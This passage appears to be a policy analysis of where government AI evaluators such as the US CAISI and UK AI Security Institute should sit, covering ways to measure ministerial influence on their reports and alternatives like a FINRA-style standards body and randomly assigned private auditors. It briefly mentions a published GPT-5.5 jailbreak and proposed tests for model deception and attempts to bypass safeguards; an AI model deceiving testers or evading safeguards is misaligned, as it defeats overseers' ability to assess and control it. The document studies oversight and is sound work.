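The most obvious method is to sort everything an evaluator published before and after an event by topic, and compare the shares. Researchers should write the categories before they read the documents, and two people should sort them separately, because many documents fit more than one category. For example, someone who files the British institute's persuasion experiments under harm to democracy will find that the institute kept some of its social research after its change of name, while someone else might file them under misuse and find that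 it kept almost none.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) provides a workable template. It sorted generative AI papers on safety and reliability into eight categories and split credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. Counted this way, universities had 438 such papers and companies had 255 between January 2020 and March 2025. Under the same rule, the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 would count as half a report for each evaluator.

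Nobody seems to have published a count like this for AI evaluators. The closest work is a short case study of the British institute in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). It describes two changes of mandate in 15 months and concludes that renaming the institute removed civil society's concerns from its scope. That conclusion fits what ministers announced, but not everything the institute later published.

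Sorting also depends on a complete list of publications. NIST's list of the American centre's work leaves out the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so anyone relying on it would count five reports on Chinese models instead of six. Even a complete list can't show whether an evaluator avoided a topic or withheld its findings. An evaluator that tested 20 American models and published results for two would have the same public record as one that tested only two and published both results.

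Coders can also record whether a finding suits the ministry. The American centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model eight months behind the American frontier, which suited Commerce. But Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* also noted that DeepSeek's model was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The centre had chosen GPT-5.4 mini because it was the most cost-competitive American model, whereas a department trying to slant the report could have picked a less competitive one.

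### Comparing countries

Comparisons between countries are most informative when two evaluators test the same model. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same cyber ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American centre's estimate for GLM-5.2 was four months. Commerce had reason to hope for a larger gap, but its evaluator's figure was at the low end of the British range.

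This is good evidence that nobody adjusted that score. But the two evaluators work together closely, so the check is not fully independent, and it doesn't cover models that only one of them tested or that neither wrote about.

Comparing what evaluators choose to study is harder. Suppose that social harms made up 40% of the American evaluator's publications before 2025 and 10% afterwards, while the British share fell from 35% to 25%. These figures are invented. A method called difference-in-differences uses the British change to estimate what would have happened in America anyway:

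American change = 10 − 40 = −30 points

British change = 25 − 35 = −10 points

estimated American effect = −30 − (−10) = −20 points

The calculation assumes that without the events specific to America, both shares would have fallen by the same amount. *Position* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It describes the renaming of both institutes, and the move of the global summits from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact", as steps in the same direction with separate causes. If the British fall came entirely from a British minister's decision, it can't be used to estimate what would have happened in America, and the American effect would be the full −30 points.

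But suppose that −20 is right. Let m be the effect of Commerce's own choices and p the effect of the President's. Then

m + p = −20

Commerce may have caused the whole fall (m = −20, p = 0), or the President may have (m = 0, p = −20). Commerce may even have resisted it (m = +5, p = −25). More precise data would not separate the two effects, because Trump and Lutnick took office about a month apart.

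The evaluator was also part of Commerce both before and after 2025, so the estimate concerns a change of leaders rather than the choice of department, which is how influence is defined.

A second American evaluator would help separate the Commerce Department's influence from the President's. Suppose that a testing team in the Energy Department had cut its share of the same work from 30% to 15%. Both teams answer to the same President, so subtracting the Energy team's change from the Commerce centre's would leave −30 − (−15) = −15 points due to whatever was particular to Commerce. This works only if the White House treated the two teams alike, and in reality it has taken an unusual interest in the Commerce centre.

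The British institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 is closer to a real experiment, because its parent department did change. But a new Prime Minister ordered the move, so the effects of the new department and the new leader are again hard to separate. A researcher could partly separate them by comparing companies. If the technology department had softened reports to attract investment, the companies negotiating over data centres at the time should have benefited most, and reports on them should change most after the move. A new Prime Minister's general attitude to AI would affect reports on all companies more evenly. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the biggest investors tend to have the most capable models.

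Small numbers are a problem too. If each evaluator had only 20 publications in each period, the 95% margin of error for the invented example would be about

1.96 × √((0.40×0.60 + 0.10×0.90 + 0.35×0.65 + 0.25×0.75) / 20) = 0.38

or 38 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from −58 to +18.

### Foreign and domestic models: a count with missing cells

The counts in the table partly answer whether evaluators treat domestic and foreign models differently. The table covers the period up to early December 2026. It counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company, as American.

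| Evaluator | Origin of models | Models tested | Models with a published report that names them as its subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | American | Unknown, at least 13 | 2 |
| US | Chinese | Unknown, at least 8 | 8 |
| US | Other | Unknown | None found |
| US | All | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | 10 |
| UK | American | Unknown, at least 4 | At least 4 |
| UK | Chinese | Unknown, at least 3 | At least 3 |
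| UK | British | Unknown | None found |
| UK | All | More than 30 by December 2025 | At least 7 |

The figure of 13 American models includes ChatGPT Agent and the models that appear in the centre's reports only for comparison.

By May 2026 the American centre had published full reports on two American models and five Chinese ones. Comparing its publication rates for the two countries requires knowing how many models from each it had tested. Suppose it had tested exactly 40 models, all American or Chinese. If 35 were American, it had reported on 6% of the American models and all of the Chinese ones. If only 12 were American, the rates would be nearly equal, at 17% and 18%.

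The first case is much more likely. In its 5 May announcement, NIST described its agreements with developers and then said the centre had completed more than 40 "such evaluations". All the partners it has announced are American. If the total includes only tests under those agreements, the centre had published full reports on fewer than 5% of them.

The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, and more than 30 by December 2025. But the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledged that it had shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. By then, its only known reports on named models were the two from 2024 that it wrote with the Americans. So the contrast between the two countries, in which Britain names American models and the United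 States does not, dates mainly from 2026.

Even a published report can be hard to classify. UK AISI and CAISI named the Chinese models in the text of their Kimi K3 assessment but called the leading models "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". British reports had already named two such models that spring, so the omission probably hid little. A researcher who only counted names would still record it as different treatment of Chinese and U.S. models.

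### System cards and deleted pages

Researchers can find a government evaluator's unpublished work by comparing its reports with system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. Some cards mention testing by a government evaluator. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, mentioned testing by the American and British institutes before release. The American evaluator published no full report on that model, though it later used the model as a comparison for DeepSeek.

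This method can show that a report is missing, but not who decided not to publish it. It also misses models that were never released and tests the developer chose not to mention. Developers could easily make the method more useful by stating in each card whether they had agreed to let the evaluator publish. If a company had agreed and no report appeared, readers could rule out a refusal of consent as the reason.

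Researchers can use dated copies of pages in web archives to see what an agency has removed. Rozen reported for Reuters that by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared. The old link first led to an error message and later redirected to the centre's website. In that announcement, NIST had attributed new terms for developers partly to the Commerce Secretary's directives, so removing it took away some of the clearest evidence of ministerial influence.

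But a deletion could have been prompted by many different people. A developer might have complained about the wording, or the White House might have wanted nothing on the record while it prepared its June order. Archives also produce false alarms. After Trump's "Super Intelligence" order, agencies edited pages that had nothing to do with the centre's work, and a program that counted changes would have recorded a burst of activity. Smaller edits need a line-by-line comparison. The Kimi K3 page, for instance, lists an update on 12 August but doesn't explain what changed.

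### Information requests

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal a ministry's actual instructions. Briefs on Australia's AI institute released this way showed who cleared advice and which office would pass findings to the public.

An American request for the White House's unpublished testing framework was less successful. On 7 August 2026 the legal advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the full text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). According to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026), the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for records. The group sued that office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury on 1 September.

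The science office then released 132 pages within two weeks, but blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little more than that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the conversation.

A researcher who wants to know which office delayed a report can request the date of each draft, the offices that received it and the dates of their replies. This would be easier to answer safely than a request for the draft itself, because it doesn't cover the technical findings. If a report spent two days at Commerce and four months at the White House, that would be fairly strong evidence that the White House was responsible for the delay. Records requests can't recover what was said in a phone call, however. Members of Congress can also ask for explanations, as Khanna did in August,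 but a letter from one member doesn't compel a department to answer.

### Asking the staff

Staff can describe calls and conversations that left no written record. The account of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House came from two anonymous former officials. Their anonymity is understandable, but it makes their motives and knowledge harder to assess. Former staff may also have been unhappier than those who stayed.

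A survey could reach current staff, including those who had quietly dropped a proposal. Its difficulty is that an institute with 30 employees can't offer convincing anonymity. One solution is to have each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully otherwise. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. If 60% answer "yes" to having dropped a project for political reasons, the true rate is about

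(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 20%

The coin adds so much noise that, with 30 respondents, the margin of error would be about 35 percentage points either way, and the result would be nearly worthless. With 300 respondents, it would be about 11 points, but reaching that number would mean pooling several countries' institutes, which would hide the differences between ministries that the survey was meant to find.

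### Pressure on commissioned research

Researchers know more about academics whom British departments pay to evaluate government policies. For *Evaluation under contract* (2014), the LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics, emailed 357 of these academics and received 204 replies. It also interviewed 22 researchers and coded 215 published reports.

Reports were much more likely to support the government's policy when officials had helped to set the questions:

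| Who set the research questions | Number of respondents | Supportive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone | 43 | 23% |
| Government | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

The first two rows differ by 27 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17. Some of that difference may have an innocent explanation, since departments might give precise instructions for programmes they already know to be working and leave the research questions open when they don't know what to expect.

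Pressure at the drafting stage was common but seems to have achieved less. Just over half of the academics had been asked to make substantial changes to their findings. Of those 89, 74% compromised, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. Yet 52% of the reports that ended in a compromise supported the policy, compared with 46% of those for which officials had requested no changes, and the difference was not statistically significant. If AI evaluators work the same way, investigators would learn more by finding out who chose the tests than by comparing drafts with final reports.

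The academics were describing their own behaviour, and their reputations depend on resisting pressure. They also worked outside government, unlike most of an AI evaluator's staff. Among the coded reports, 62% of those by in-house researchers were positive, compared with 52% of those by academics, but the numbers were too small to establish a real difference. The LSE GV314 Group thought research managers inside departments helped by standing between the academics and the policy officials. An evaluator's director might do the same if the director's own job is secure.

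The survey can't show whether placement matters, because the group didn't compare departments. Some departments had commissioned so few reports that a comparison could have identified the respondents. Several academics said that departments differed greatly, and one said they wouldn't touch a certain department "with a bargepole".

*Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?* (Vaganay, 2014) studied whether British departments biased evaluations of their own policies. The thesis drew on 17 interviews and more than 230 pilots and experiments from four departments between 1997 and 2010. It found little overt evidence of crude bias or bad design, which gives some support to in-house testing.

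In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a Cochrane review of 75 papers on how funding affects drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on whether a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. An AI evaluator could do the same by choosing a convenient comparison model, even if every score in its report were correct.

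A ministry doesn't sell the models its evaluator tests, so its bias may well be smaller than a drug company's. It may also be harder to detect, because the medical researchers had thousands of studies to compare and the American centre has published only eight full reports on named models.

### What an evaluator would have to release

An evaluator could make the question much easier to answer by keeping a register and publishing most of it. The register would need to include:

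- every proposed test, who proposed it and why the evaluator accepted or rejected it
- every model tested and the developer's country
- the staff time and computing spent on each topic
- each request for access that a developer refused or limited
- for each finished test, the date of the draft, the offices that reviewed it, what they asked to change and who objected to publication

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for evaluation reports that includes some of this, such as who receives which findings, when the results will be published and what the public version will omit. The checklist describes evaluations that took place, so it does not cover rejected proposals. The list of those proposals matters at least as much, because the British survey suggests that governments have the most effect when they decide what to study.

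Secrecy is a weaker argument against a register than against publishing full reports. The evaluator could publish totals every quarter and wait until six months after a model's release to name it. An entry might read: "We finished 14 tests, 11 of American models and three of Chinese models. We published four reports. Developers objected to publishing five of the others, security agencies objected to three and the ministry objected to two." Such an entry would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and a year of entries would fill most of the unknown cells in the table above.

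A register would still miss tests that staff were too afraid to propose, so it would work best alongside an anonymous survey run by outsiders. It would also need to cover more than one parent ministry. Of the seven evaluators, only the British institute has changed parent departments, so only its register could be used to compare two. The institute could still compile one for its years in the technology department and continue it in the Cabinet Office.

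## Arguments for and against, and the alternatives

No evaluator has published such a register, so people who argue about where evaluators belong have to rely partly on untested premises. Few of them want to move an existing body to a different ministry. Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna objected to the halt in the American centre's publications, but neither asked to move the centre. In Britain, ControlAI wanted to turn the institute into a regulator but keep it under the technology department. Reformers who want bigger changes mostly propose a new body with more power.

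### The case for an economic ministry

Supporters usually argue first that a developer will more readily share an unreleased model with a body that can't punish it. In a letter defending the American centre, the Office of Senator Budd called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies. Five developers have signed agreements with the centre without any law requiring it, which is decent evidence that companies will share models with a body that has no powers, but not that they share more readily than they would with a regulator. Drug companies give unreleased products to regulators that can reject them, because they can't legally sell the products otherwise. Supporters can fairly reply that the United States has no such law for AI models, so for now the testers need developers' goodwill.

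The argument also assumes that the evaluator's parent department poses no threat to the companies being tested, but Commerce does. Howard Lutnick signed the letter that led Anthropic to take down two of its models in June 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the export controls he imposed as effectively a licensing regime. Commerce lifted them after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that the centre had tested both its earlier safeguards and its new ones, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. The company was therefore cooperating with testers whose parent department could keep its best products off the market, which may be partly why it cooperated.

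Developers also share models with evaluators outside any ministry. The law professor Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that four laboratories gave the private evaluator METR a month's access to unreleased models in the spring of 2026. So there is evidence that evaluators can get access without legal power, but little evidence that being in an economic ministry improves it.

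Companies may also become less willing to cooperate voluntarily. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. A company lawyer who takes that advice will hesitate over a testing agreement with any department.

The premise that NIST already has the measurement skill is better supported. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the American centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Moving the centre would risk losing such people to companies that pay far more.

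But skill alone has not produced many visible findings. Transformer noted that the accounts OpenAI published of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published of Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The British institute has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money, which may explain much of the difference. Developers also decide which findings to mention, and some American findings may be secret.

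Expertise in testing frontier models is limited everywhere. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that there is no settled science of such testing and that no institution has done it at scale. Tabassi was formerly NIST's chief AI adviser and Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, so between them they know the two most likely American hosts for AI oversight well.

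Supporters also argue that findings made at a standards institute can pass into standards that firms adopt. NIST describes testing, guidelines and standards as parts of one effort, and companies follow its documents voluntarily. But supporters lack an example of the whole sequence, in which a test of a frontier model changes a standard and companies then change their behaviour. The November 2026 draft on measuring uplift comes close, but it is only a draft. The claim is therefore mostly an inference from NIST's success in other fields.

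One proposal would tie AI evaluation more closely to trade promotion. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a research centre that Commerce would sponsor but not run from day to day. The laboratory would evaluate models, develop the benchmarks behind international standards, and supply expertise for export promotion and trade negotiations. A laboratory whose benchmarks help American companies win foreign customers would be in an awkward position if the same benchmarks showed an American model failing.

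A host ministry that favours innovation may also help an evaluator survive a change of government. The American body survived one, and Transformer's sources said it was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden. Budd's defence of the body, which stressed competition with China, suggests how an economic mission can win support from politicians who dislike safety regulation.

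Critics can object that the body survived by changing its remit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called its first renaming "more than cosmetic". Supporters can reply that a later government can restore a remit much more easily than it can reassemble a team. But nobody knows whether the team would have been closed if it had been in another department, and the British institute has outlasted both the government that founded it and the department that housed it. The American case is consistent with the premise but can't establish it alone.

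Finally, a civilian host can publish more than a security agency can. NIST's face recognition reports and the British institute's reports on named models are good evidence that economic ministries sometimes allow embarrassing findings to be published. The NSA's new tests of cyber ability are classified from the start. The reported halt of June 2026 shows that this advantage is limited, but even after it the centre published more than outsiders can expect from a classified programme.

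### The case against

Critics' first concern is the minister's incentives. The Commerce Department's stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer reported that some members of Congress had considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department because this mission could conflict with safety. Gavin Freeguard's complaint that Britain's technology department defers to American companies supports the same concern, as does the multitask model.

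There is good evidence that economic ministers have growth targets, but less evidence that other officials care less about growth. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the department to work with the company to restore access, according to Transformer. In that case, the pressure came from outside the economic ministry that had imposed the restriction. Critics reply that a Commerce Secretary has the same commercial goals every day, whereas a chief of staff takes an interest only in a crisis.

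The next premise, that the minister controls the oversight body, is the best documented. NIST attributed its new terms for developers partly to the Secretary's directives. The objection is that the White House also exercises control, and outsiders can't always tell who made a decision. Most accounts attribute Collin Burns's removal as director to the White House, but The Daily Signal reported that Commerce selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. Both accounts could be accurate if Commerce made a choice that the White House wanted. Moving the body to a new parent organization would remove only the minister's share of this control, though that would still have some benefit.

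Publication is discretionary in all seven countries. Supporters of this discretion argue that an evaluator required to publish everything would help attackers and lose access to unreleased models. This argument hardly applies to overall scores for models already on sale.

Critics then conclude that ministries delay or soften adverse findings. This part of their argument depends most on inference, because no commerce, industry or technology minister is publicly known to have changed an AI evaluator's result. The British institute published the GPT-5.5 jailbreak while its minister's department was OpenAI's partner, and the American centre put Chinese models closer to American ones than Commerce would have liked. The absence of full reports on American models since 2024 is consistent with the critics' argument, but it could also result from confidentiality terms and White House pressure.

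A stronger criticism is that ministries influence which subjects are studied, and therefore which findings exist. If nobody studies a subject, there is no report for a minister to soften. The survey of British academics supports this argument only indirectly, because they were evaluating government policies rather than AI models.

The last premise is that even the appearance of influence lowers trust. Khanna's letter to Lutnick is one small piece of evidence, since he clearly did not assume that the department had scientific reasons for its decisions about the centre. But nobody seems to have surveyed the public or foreign governments on whether they trust an evaluator in a commerce ministry less than one elsewhere. Developers may well find such an evaluator more trustworthy for the same reason that campaigners distrust it.

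### Other homes for an evaluator

Four alternatives have serious supporters. Each improves on an economic ministry in at least one respect:

| Home | Access to unreleased models | Expertise | Openness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic ministry | Voluntary, with fairly willing developers | Measurement and standards; borrows knowledge of weapons | May publish, but has no duty to | Weak from both minister and head of government |
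| Security agency | Voluntary on paper but hard to refuse | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons | Poor | Little commercial pressure, but close to the head of government |
| Standalone agency | Compulsory if its law says so | Must recruit a new team | Depends on its law | No parent minister, but the US President can dismiss its head |
| Industry-funded standards body | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Can pay industry salaries | Undecided | More distant from ministers, less from developers |
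| Private auditors and a clearinghouse | Depends on which companies join | Spread across many organisations | Undecided | Good from developers if they can't choose their auditor |

Moving the centre to another civilian department would do less than any of these. The Energy Department has nuclear expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could probably run better tests of AI models for weapons risks. But that agreement makes the department a partner of the companies, and the department also leads the Genesis Mission, which exists to accelerate AI research. The State Department has diplomatic expertise but would need to borrow almost everything else.

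### Security agencies

Under Trump's June 2026 order, the NSA helps set the classified threshold for dangerous cyber ability, and its director also decides which models exceed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to this concentration of authority. If the NSA sets the threshold in the wrong place, no outside expert can notice.

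Liu proposes adding an assessor from outside the NSA. The Defense Department already pays for research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. One of these centres would check the evidence, and the security agencies would still make the decision. The extra step would take some of the 30 days available for testing, but it would be an inexpensive way to catch mistakes.

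This would improve the science more than the openness. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the companies that receive powerful models early. Secrecy also puts small companies at a commercial disadvantage, because they have to guess at tests that a large company can prepare for once it has read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish its testing framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

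The security agencies' main advantage is knowing how real attackers work. Budd wanted the NSA and the civilian centre to test models together for this reason, and that seems better than choosing between them. A security agency alone would probably neglect dangers that don't resemble an attack, such as a medical chatbot that gives worse advice to some patients.

### A standalone agency

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place, and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, favours an office that could block releases, according to Gadinis. Thune told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), *Thune sees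 role for Congress on AI*). A draft by Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A law like this would solve the access problem, because a company could not release a model without submitting it. It would also free the agency from a commerce minister's growth targets. These are large gains, and no arrangement inside an economic ministry currently offers both.

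In the United States, however, a standalone agency can no longer be as independent of the President as Congress once intended. Federal trade commissioners had seven-year terms, and the law allowed the President to remove them early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this protection was unconstitutional. The President can now dismiss the heads of many similar agencies at will (Mayer Brown (2026), *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*). The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. In a separate, narrow decision the same day, the court said the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her (Bomboy (2026), *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

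Gadinis concludes that every proposal for an American AI agency ends with an official whom the President can fire. He is right about dismissal, but he may be too pessimistic about the agency's other protections. A President would still need Congress to repeal the agency's duties or abolish the agency, and courts could enforce those duties. The ruling does not apply in Britain or Japan, whose legislatures could still protect the head of an evaluator from dismissal.

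The more immediate difficulty is passing a law. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At the end of that month, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump instead. It had no penalties and left the companies to police themselves (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth*, 2026).

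### The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an alternative in July 2026. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms pay for and must join. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator.

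Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how the AI version would work:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not anyone can download it.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release.
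3. The body tests for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, developers must pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States.

At first the body would consult developers when designing its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train models to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

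Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly praised the proposal, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers had complained about unpredictable government action. OpenAI, for example, had significantly changed a model at officials' request but considered the request excessive. A body with published tests would at least let companies know what to expect.

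Bessent helped to develop a similar plan under which an AI regulator would report to the SEC. Hassabis hoped to have a body running by the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). But the administration's draft executive order for a new regulator stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September OpenAI announced that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The name they had in mind was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026)).

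The strongest argument for the proposal is funding. Hassabis argues that the body needs industry money to attract first-class researchers and buy enough computing power, and the American centre's budget supports the point. But the comparison with FINRA is weak because FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so the average member provides about 0.03% of what members pay. If five AI developers shared the cost of a new body equally, each would provide 20%, and a threat by one of them to leave would be much harder to ignore.

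Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the generous ratings that followed helped destroy trust in the system. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can develop industry ties. Foreign governments might also be reluctant to accept safety ratings from a body that American companies finance.

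One proposal is to divide the work. Neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" means, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. A developer would commit money and access together for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. The arrangement would cover models that companies use internally and never release, which today's agreements may miss.

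Smaller developers have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects start-ups for a while, but not a company that is about to reach the threshold and finds that its rivals helped to write the test. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, makes a broader case against relying on the industry in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). He is chiefly concerned that laboratories' decisions should serve the public interest.

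Gadinis thinks a private body can become independent if governments make independence a condition of recognising it. The accounting profession founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 its board members became full-time and gave up their ties to firms, and in 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. This is an encouraging precedent, but the reforms took decades, and AI developers release new models every few months.

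### Private auditors and a clearinghouse

A government could accredit many private testers instead of creating one new one. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose this in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Developers currently test their own models or choose an outside firm to do it. Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, collect fees from developers that join and assign auditors to models.

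The neutral assignment matters most. Suppose that five accredited auditors would find a certain flaw 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% of the time. A developer that wants a clean report hires the last one. With random assignment, the chance of finding the flaw rises to the average:

(90 + 80 + 70 + 60 + 30) / 5 = 66%

The strict auditors also stop losing customers to the lenient one, so they have less reason to become lenient themselves.

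Pollution auditing offers good evidence for this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there in which some factories had auditors chosen for them at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

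The rechecking may have mattered as much as the random choice, but it is harder to do for AI. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, while two competent AI testers can disagree about what a model can do. A clearinghouse could still have a second team repeat some audits and investigate large differences.

An opt-in scheme also lets developers that expect a bad result stay out. The draft Great American AI Act would partly address this by requiring large developers to have a licensed auditor, although they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

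Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because the Slaughter ruling weakened independent agencies. But their proposed clearinghouse would be a federal body with an appointed head, and a President who disliked an auditor's findings might press it to withdraw the auditor's accreditation. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Department's own AI centre would license the auditors, so the economic ministry, which now influences one evaluator, would influence who can become an evaluator. Private auditing is still an improvement if several auditors can publish, because several organisations are harder to silence than one.

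### Safeguards that leave the evaluator where it is

A government could also keep the evaluator in its economic ministry and restrict what the ministry can do with it.

A fixed term for the evaluator's head would address the most visible weakness of the American centre, which has had four heads since early 2024. A single term of, say, six years would work better than a renewable one, because the head would not need to seek reappointment. After Slaughter, it is unclear how far Congress could protect the head from dismissal. The ruling concerned people who run agencies, and older decisions let Congress protect some lower officials with narrow duties, so the director of a small testing centre might still qualify. Britain and Japan could set a fixed term by ordinary law. A fixed term would not fill a vacancy, however, and ministers who can't dismiss a director tend to take more care to appoint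 one they like.

A separate budget line would stop a minister from quietly moving the money elsewhere. Secure funding matters because a centre with temporary money will find it hard to hire people for long projects. About a third of the American centre's roughly $15 million for 2026 came from a government modernisation fund, as a loan spread over two years, according to Transformer. But the legislature can still cut a separate line, and the minister can still decide what the money buys, so this safeguard would protect the evaluator's existence better than its choice of tests.

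A duty to publish within a set time would do more for openness. The period could start on the day a model goes on sale, so that a ministry couldn't delay a report by calling the test unfinished. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure that would suit such a duty: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. The law could require the rating within 90 days and let the evaluator withhold the rest from the public. Developers might threaten to stop lending models, but none of the companies that the British institute has named in critical reports has publicly withdrawn. In the United States, Congress would also have to narrow the consent clause in H.R. 9363.

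A deadline needs someone to enforce it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline. The government could have fined the late sponsors but had not. An AI evaluator's deadline would be more credible if an auditor who answers to the legislature published a list of late reports.

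Even a perfectly enforced deadline leaves the ministry free to choose the tests, which is probably where it has most influence. An outside scientific board could help by seeing the full list of proposed tests, including the rejected ones, and publishing its view of what the evaluator had neglected. Some members would need security clearances, and none should have financial ties to a developer, which rules out many of the people who know most about frontier models. Ministers could also fill the board with friends. The accounting model partly addresses this by letting outsiders veto appointments but not interfere in the technical work.

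NIST's existing advisory committee reviewed the Dual_EC_DRBG affair only after the standard had been in use for years. A board that met every three months and could publish without the minister's permission would be more likely to raise a problem with an AI model while it was still on sale.
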